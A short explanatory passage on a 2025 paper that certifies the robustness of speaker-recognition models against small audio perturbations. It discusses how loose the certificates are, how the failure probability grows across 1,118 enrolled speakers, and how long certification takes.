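In the version Korzh and colleagues published at a 2025 conference, the certified accuracy curves extend only to a radius of 0.01. Spread evenly over a clip, that is a change of about 0.00005 per value, on a scale from −1 to 1. The researchers call the certificates loose because the systems withstood a standard attack much better than the certified accuracy suggests. Further training with noise didn't significantly improve the one model they tried it on, which had already been trained on noisy speech.

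The failure probability is a more serious problem. The procedure needs one confidence interval for each enrolled speaker and one for the radius, and each may fail with probability α. For K speakers, the paper gives the total failure probability as 1 − (1 − α)^(K+1), which is 67% with α = 0.001 and 1,118 speakers. The intervals are conservative, so actual failures are probably much rarer, but guaranteeing 99.9% confidence overall would require an α of about 0.0000009 per interval.

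Certifying one audio clip took about 30 seconds with the fastest model and 4,300 seconds with models that couldn't process several copies at once. Longer clips sometimes had higher certified accuracy because the extra speech made the speaker easier to recognize, even though the same l2 radius allows a smaller change per value in a longer clip.
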